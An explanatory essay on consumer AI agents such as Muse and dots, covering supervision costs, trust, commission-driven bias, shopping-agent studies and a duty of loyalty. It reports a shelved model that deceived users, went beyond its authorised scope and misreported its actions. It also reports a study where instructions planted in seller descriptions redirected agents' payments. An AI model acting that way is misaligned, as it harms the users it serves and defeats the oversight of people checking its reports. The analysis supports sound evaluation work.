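The technology journalist Casey Newton estimated that his dot did about two hours of work for roughly 15 minutes of his own effort, according to Newsroom America. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and filled in much of an insurance form. If a Plus subscriber saves the same net 1.75 hours in a month and values her time at $20 an hour, she gains $35 worth of time for her $20 subscription. She comes out ahead only if the agent's errors cost her less than $15.

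If her agent makes three errors a month, like the one with 99.5% accuracy, and each takes six minutes to correct, the errors cost her $6 a month and she is still $9 ahead. But if one error in 100 is serious and costs $500, she loses another 0.03 × $500, or $15, a month on average, which puts her $6 behind. She will probably go for years without a serious error and believe the whole time that the agent is saving her money.

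With the same supervision and a total expected loss of $21, the break-even point depends on the plan:

| Price per month | Hours the agent must save |
|---|---|
| Free | 1.3 |
| $20 | 2.3 |
| $100 | 6.3 |

Someone who values her time at $80 an hour needs to save only about 46 minutes to break even on the $20 plan. But errors may also cost her more if she uses the agent for more valuable work.

More supervision can cost more than it saves. An extra half hour of checking costs the subscriber $10. If she catches serious errors only as often as the testers in Anthropic's coding study refused dangerous commands, the checking saves her about $2. A spending limit that takes two minutes to set may reduce *E* far more.

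The formula leaves out money that the agent finds for her and losses to other people. In OpenAI's example of the television that became $300 cheaper, a successful refund would pay for 15 months of Plus.

*T* is the hardest number to find. Newton only estimated it after limited testing, and people can be badly wrong about how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' error is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of a new agent. Anthropic could get a better figure by giving Duet to a random half of its waiting list and comparing how long both groups spend on their paperwork over the next few months.

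## How far can users trust an agent run by a company with its own interests?

An agent that saves its user two hours a week can still leave her worse off if it overpays for what it buys and tells her it found the best price. She needs an agent that is *competent* enough to do the job, *truthful* about what it did, and *loyal*, meaning that it chooses what is best for her even when its provider would earn more from something else.

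An agent can be competent and truthful without acting in its user's interest. Suppose it finds two equally good flights, books the more expensive one because that airline pays the agent's provider a commission, and reports the price correctly. The agent has booked a good flight and said nothing false, but the user has paid too much and never learns about the cheaper flight.

One incident often doesn't show whether an agent lacked competence or loyalty. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that, while Robb was selling another item, Muse seemingly suggested he would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged the error. If a human broker had done this, Robb might have suspected a secret deal with the buyer. A pattern of errors would be better evidence, because an incompetent agent's errors should sometimes favour the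 user and sometimes the other side, while a disloyal agent's would mostly favour whoever pays its provider.

### Trust that matches the evidence

Trust is warranted when the user relies on the agent about as much as the evidence supports. John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that machine designers should aim for such appropriate trust, which may be less than people already have.

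How much a user should rely on an agent also depends on what an error would cost. Suppose the agent gets one confirmation in 200 wrong, and the user can check each one in a minute. If she values her time at $20 an hour, each check costs her about 33 cents. If a mistake would mean a wasted trip that costs her $30, the average loss from not checking is 15 cents per confirmation, so she does better not to check. If a mistake would lose her a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit, the average loss is $5, so she does better to check.

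Robb trusted Muse too much in the keyboard sale. He later learned that it had shared his address because he had chosen "always allow" when he first gave it access to his Facebook Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had expected Muse to still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Muse did have a standing permission of a sort, which supports Meta's side of the dispute, but Robb hadn't understood how much it covered.

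Users also lose out when they trust an agent too little. A user who rereads every listing gains nothing from the agent, and one who never connects her email won't hear about the $300 refund on her television. Robb largely disconnected Muse from his apps after the sale. That makes sense for apps where Muse can message strangers, but a bad sale is weak evidence that it can't organize a calendar.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

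On 28 September 2026, the day before dots launched, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on how it reported its actions.

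These faults are especially serious in an agent that works unsupervised. Yet Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. A user who judged the two models by the work they finished might well have preferred GPT-6.1 Astra, even though it was less truthful.

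OpenAI gave up a release planned for October, which is some evidence that it takes false reports seriously. But users can't tell from "worse than its predecessor" how often either model misreports its work, and dots launched with that predecessor. OpenAI also ran the tests itself. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire have since begun evaluating the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring, partly in a secure environment on site. The protocols cover conflicts of interest and publication. The most helpful result for users would be a published rate of false reports per thousand tasks.

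A user can check some of an agent's reports herself, because many actions leave a record that the agent didn't write. If the agent reports that it has cancelled a subscription, her next card statement will show whether it did. If it says it emailed her landlord, the email should be in her sent folder. The claim "I compared 40 flats and this was the best" is harder to check, though a log kept by separate software could at least show which pages the agent loaded.

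Checking reports at random is better than checking only those that look odd, because a convincing false report looks normal. But catching one this way can take months. If an agent misreports one task in 50 and the user checks ten reports a month, she has an 18% chance of catching a false one in the first month and 70% within six months.

### How a provider's income can tilt a choice

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones. One charges $180 and pays the agent's provider nothing. The other charges $184 and pays a 5% commission, or $9.20. A loyal agent picks the cheaper shop. But suppose the agent scores each offer by subtracting the price and adding *k* times the commission:

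- Cheaper shop: −180
- Dearer shop: −184 + 9.2*k*

The agent picks the more expensive shop if it values a dollar for its provider at more than about 43 cents for the user (*k* > 0.43). She loses only $4 and receives the right headphones on time, so she has no reason to complain.

A provider that tests two versions of its agent and keeps the one that earns more may select a biased version without anyone intending it or writing *k* into the software. Even if every shop pays the same percentage, as might happen with Meta's planned fee on sales, the provider earns more when users buy more expensive products. A flat fee per sale would remove the incentive to favour those products, but the provider would still earn nothing when the agent rightly advises against buying.

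Commissions can also make an agent too quick to close a deal. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area, including about 3,300 in which estate agents sold their own homes. Estate agents left their own homes on the market 9.5 days longer than comparable homes of clients and sold them for 3.7% more. An estate agent gets only a small part of any increase in price, so has little financial reason to wait for a better offer on a client's home. Similarly, a provider that takes a 2% commission would earn only 60 cents more if its AI agent got a user another $30 for a bicycle, and the computing needed to bargain for it might cost more than that.

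Advertising could influence what a proactive agent chooses to mention. When OpenAI announced advertisements for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence answers. But if an agent remarks, without being asked, that the user's running shoes are a year old, the user can't judge the remark by how well it answers a question, and may not be able to tell whether it is a useful reminder or the start of a sales pitch.

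A provider may also own a marketplace. Muse could advertise a user's bicycle on Meta's Facebook Marketplace when another site would have brought a better price. Google faced a similar conflict when it ran both a search engine and a price-comparison service. In 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion for placing its own service prominently in search results and pushing rivals down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four, and people who saw a full page of plausible results had little reason to wonder what was missing. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

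An agent may miss results for reasons other than disloyalty. Muse can't buy from Amazon, which has blocked it, so it may miss the lowest price even if it is loyal to the user. It should tell the user that it didn't look there.

### Tests of shopping agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to see how well agents buy things for people. The largest version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, and a language model represented each one. Customers wanted a meal or a contractor with certain features, such as outdoor seating. Their agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid.

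The researchers scored a purchase as its value to the customer minus the price, and set the value at twice the average price of what she wanted. If a meal costs $20 on average, getting it for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. An $18 meal without the outdoor seating she asked for scores −18, because the researchers set the value of a purchase that misses any requirement at zero.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible score when the researchers gave the agents the three best matches. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the list of results grew from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

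Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Even GPT-4.1, when hiring contractors, took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in only 13.3%. Suppose three shops' prices fall at random between $90 and $110. The first offer averages $100 and the cheapest of the three averages $95, so an agent that always takes the first offer would cost its user about $5 extra per purchase.

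Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes, because every agent had instructions to serve its customer. But a company that runs both the agent and the marketplace could exploit the agent's bias toward the first offer by delivering its preferred seller's offer first, without ever instructing the agent to be disloyal. Ordinary software could prevent this by holding all offers until a deadline and then shuffling them.

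Sellers can try to exploit agents too. The researchers added fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors and instructions to the agents to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations, while the planted instructions often redirected all the payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller models. These models are now old, so the results don't describe Muse or dots. The simulation is open-source, so anyone could repeat the tests on a current model.

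In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues tested AI models in a mock online shop, randomly changing products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row of the page. They were less likely to buy products marked as sponsored and more likely to buy those the shop endorsed. Honest advertising labels therefore give users some protection, but a marketplace could get round them by endorsing the products it wants to sell.

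### Should providers owe a duty of loyalty?

In EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the US privacy group, warns that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest. Human agents have such a duty. A broker buying a house for a client may not take a secret payment from the seller, and a lawyer may not use a client's secrets against the client.

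Courts might not extend this duty of loyalty to providers on their own. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers, and took commissions from the lenders, owed the customers no such duty, because they were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. A provider that earns money from shops could make the same argument.

Some legal scholars therefore want legislators to create the duty. Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies that hold people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with obligations like a doctor's or lawyer's. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed a similar idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Applied to a shopping agent, the duty would forbid the provider from letting commissions affect the agent's choices or telling a shop the most the user would pay.

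US law already applies such a duty to automated investment advice. In 2022 Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, over its robo-adviser, which kept part of each customer's money in cash. The SEC, the financial regulator, said Schwab's own data showed that holding this cash would lower returns under most market conditions, while an affiliated bank profited by lending the cash out. Customers could hardly have proved this themselves, because they could see how much cash they held but not why.

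Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit when users lose. Balkin replies that a company must obey the law before it pursues profit, and that a new duty would be part of the law. He seems right. But Khan and Pozen also worry that a vague duty would make companies look trustworthy without changing how they earn money. The Chicago estate agents are a reason to take this worry seriously, because they too had legal duties to their clients.

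Bias is easier to test for in an AI agent than in an estate agent, because an auditor can repeat the same task under different commissions. The auditor gives the AI agent the same request and the same offers a few thousand times, changing only the commission. If the agent picks a more expensive pair of headphones more often when that pair pays a commission, it is biased. Nobody has to decide which headphones are best, so the test also answers much of the complaint that "best interest" is too vague. It would miss bias in which offers the agent finds, so the auditor would have to test the search as well.

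Another objection is that a strict duty could end free agents, which would hurt people who can't pay $20 a month. A provider could still charge every shop the same flat fee, and a rule could allow other payments as long as users know about them. But disclosure alone is a weak remedy. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, and people didn't discount the advice nearly enough.

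Any duty of loyalty that providers owe users should not allow an agent to lie for its user, just as a lawyer may not lie for a client. This should hold even when the lie may serve the user, for example by getting a better price from a buyer.

### What Muse and dots keep

An agent's provider learns a lot about the user, including what she earns and what she would pay. The Muse app's privacy disclosures list 31 types of data, which put it second in a comparison by the security company Surfshark (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison*). This count is only a rough guide, because one type of data can be a single phone number or a whole inbox. The companies' rules on what happens to the data matter more. In the table, the entries for Muse draw on Meta and Grantham-Philips, and those for dots draw on Grantham-Philips and OpenAI's general rules for its consumer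 services.

| Question | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company train models on it? | Yes, unless the user opts out | Depends on the user's settings; no by default for business accounts |
| Do advertisers benefit? | Meta doesn't share conversations, or data on the user's cloud machine, with its ad systems | OpenAI doesn't sell data or share conversations with advertisers |
| What can the user delete? | Message history, and specific things Muse has learned | Chats, which OpenAI removes within 30 days, with exceptions |
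| What happens when she withdraws access? | Muse can't fetch more from that service | If she stops memory sharing with ChatGPT, the dot keeps what it already received |

Withdrawing an agent's access to an account doesn't delete the data it has already collected. An agent can read all of a credit card's past transactions within seconds, as Bagheri points out, so disconnecting the account a minute later stops only future reading. Even after a user deletes a chat, OpenAI may keep it if the company has separated it from the user's identity or needs it for security or legal reasons. If a model has already trained on a chat, deleting the chat doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

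People at the company may also see the data. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read users' content to investigate abuse, give support, deal with legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

Meta's promise about advertising covers Muse but not its other assistant, Meta AI. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with Meta AI to choose advertisements in many countries. Details of a purchase that Muse makes could also reach Meta's ad systems, because many shops report their sales to Meta to measure how well their advertisements work.

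Users can't check most of these promises. Meta said in September that later in 2026 it would introduce a version of Muse's machine that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so Meta could not read her data. If it works as described, she would have to rely much less on the company's intentions.

### What people say and what they do

People often use AI that they say they don't trust. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly. Among employees who used it at work, 66% had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, 73% were willing to let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day activities.

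Neither result shows how many people would let an agent pay. Both surveys predate Muse and dots, and "assist" could mean anything from suggesting a recipe to ordering the food. A better question would specify the action, the spending limit and whether the user must approve it first, for example "Would you let an AI agent spend up to $50 on groceries without asking you first?" Even then, people who have never used an agent may not know what they would do.

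Muse still passed 10 million users within about six weeks of its launch. But that figure doesn't measure how far users trust it, because it includes both those who approve every purchase and those who approve none. Robb's later behaviour would also be hard to classify. He cut back Muse's access, said he might restore it one day, and began testing Grok Bot, a rival agent from Elon Musk's X.

Meta and OpenAI could publish better evidence, such as how many users give standing permission for messages or payments and how many withdraw it after a mistake. Those numbers could still overstate trust. Robb, for example, would have counted as a trusting user because he chose "always allow", even though he expected Muse to ask him first.
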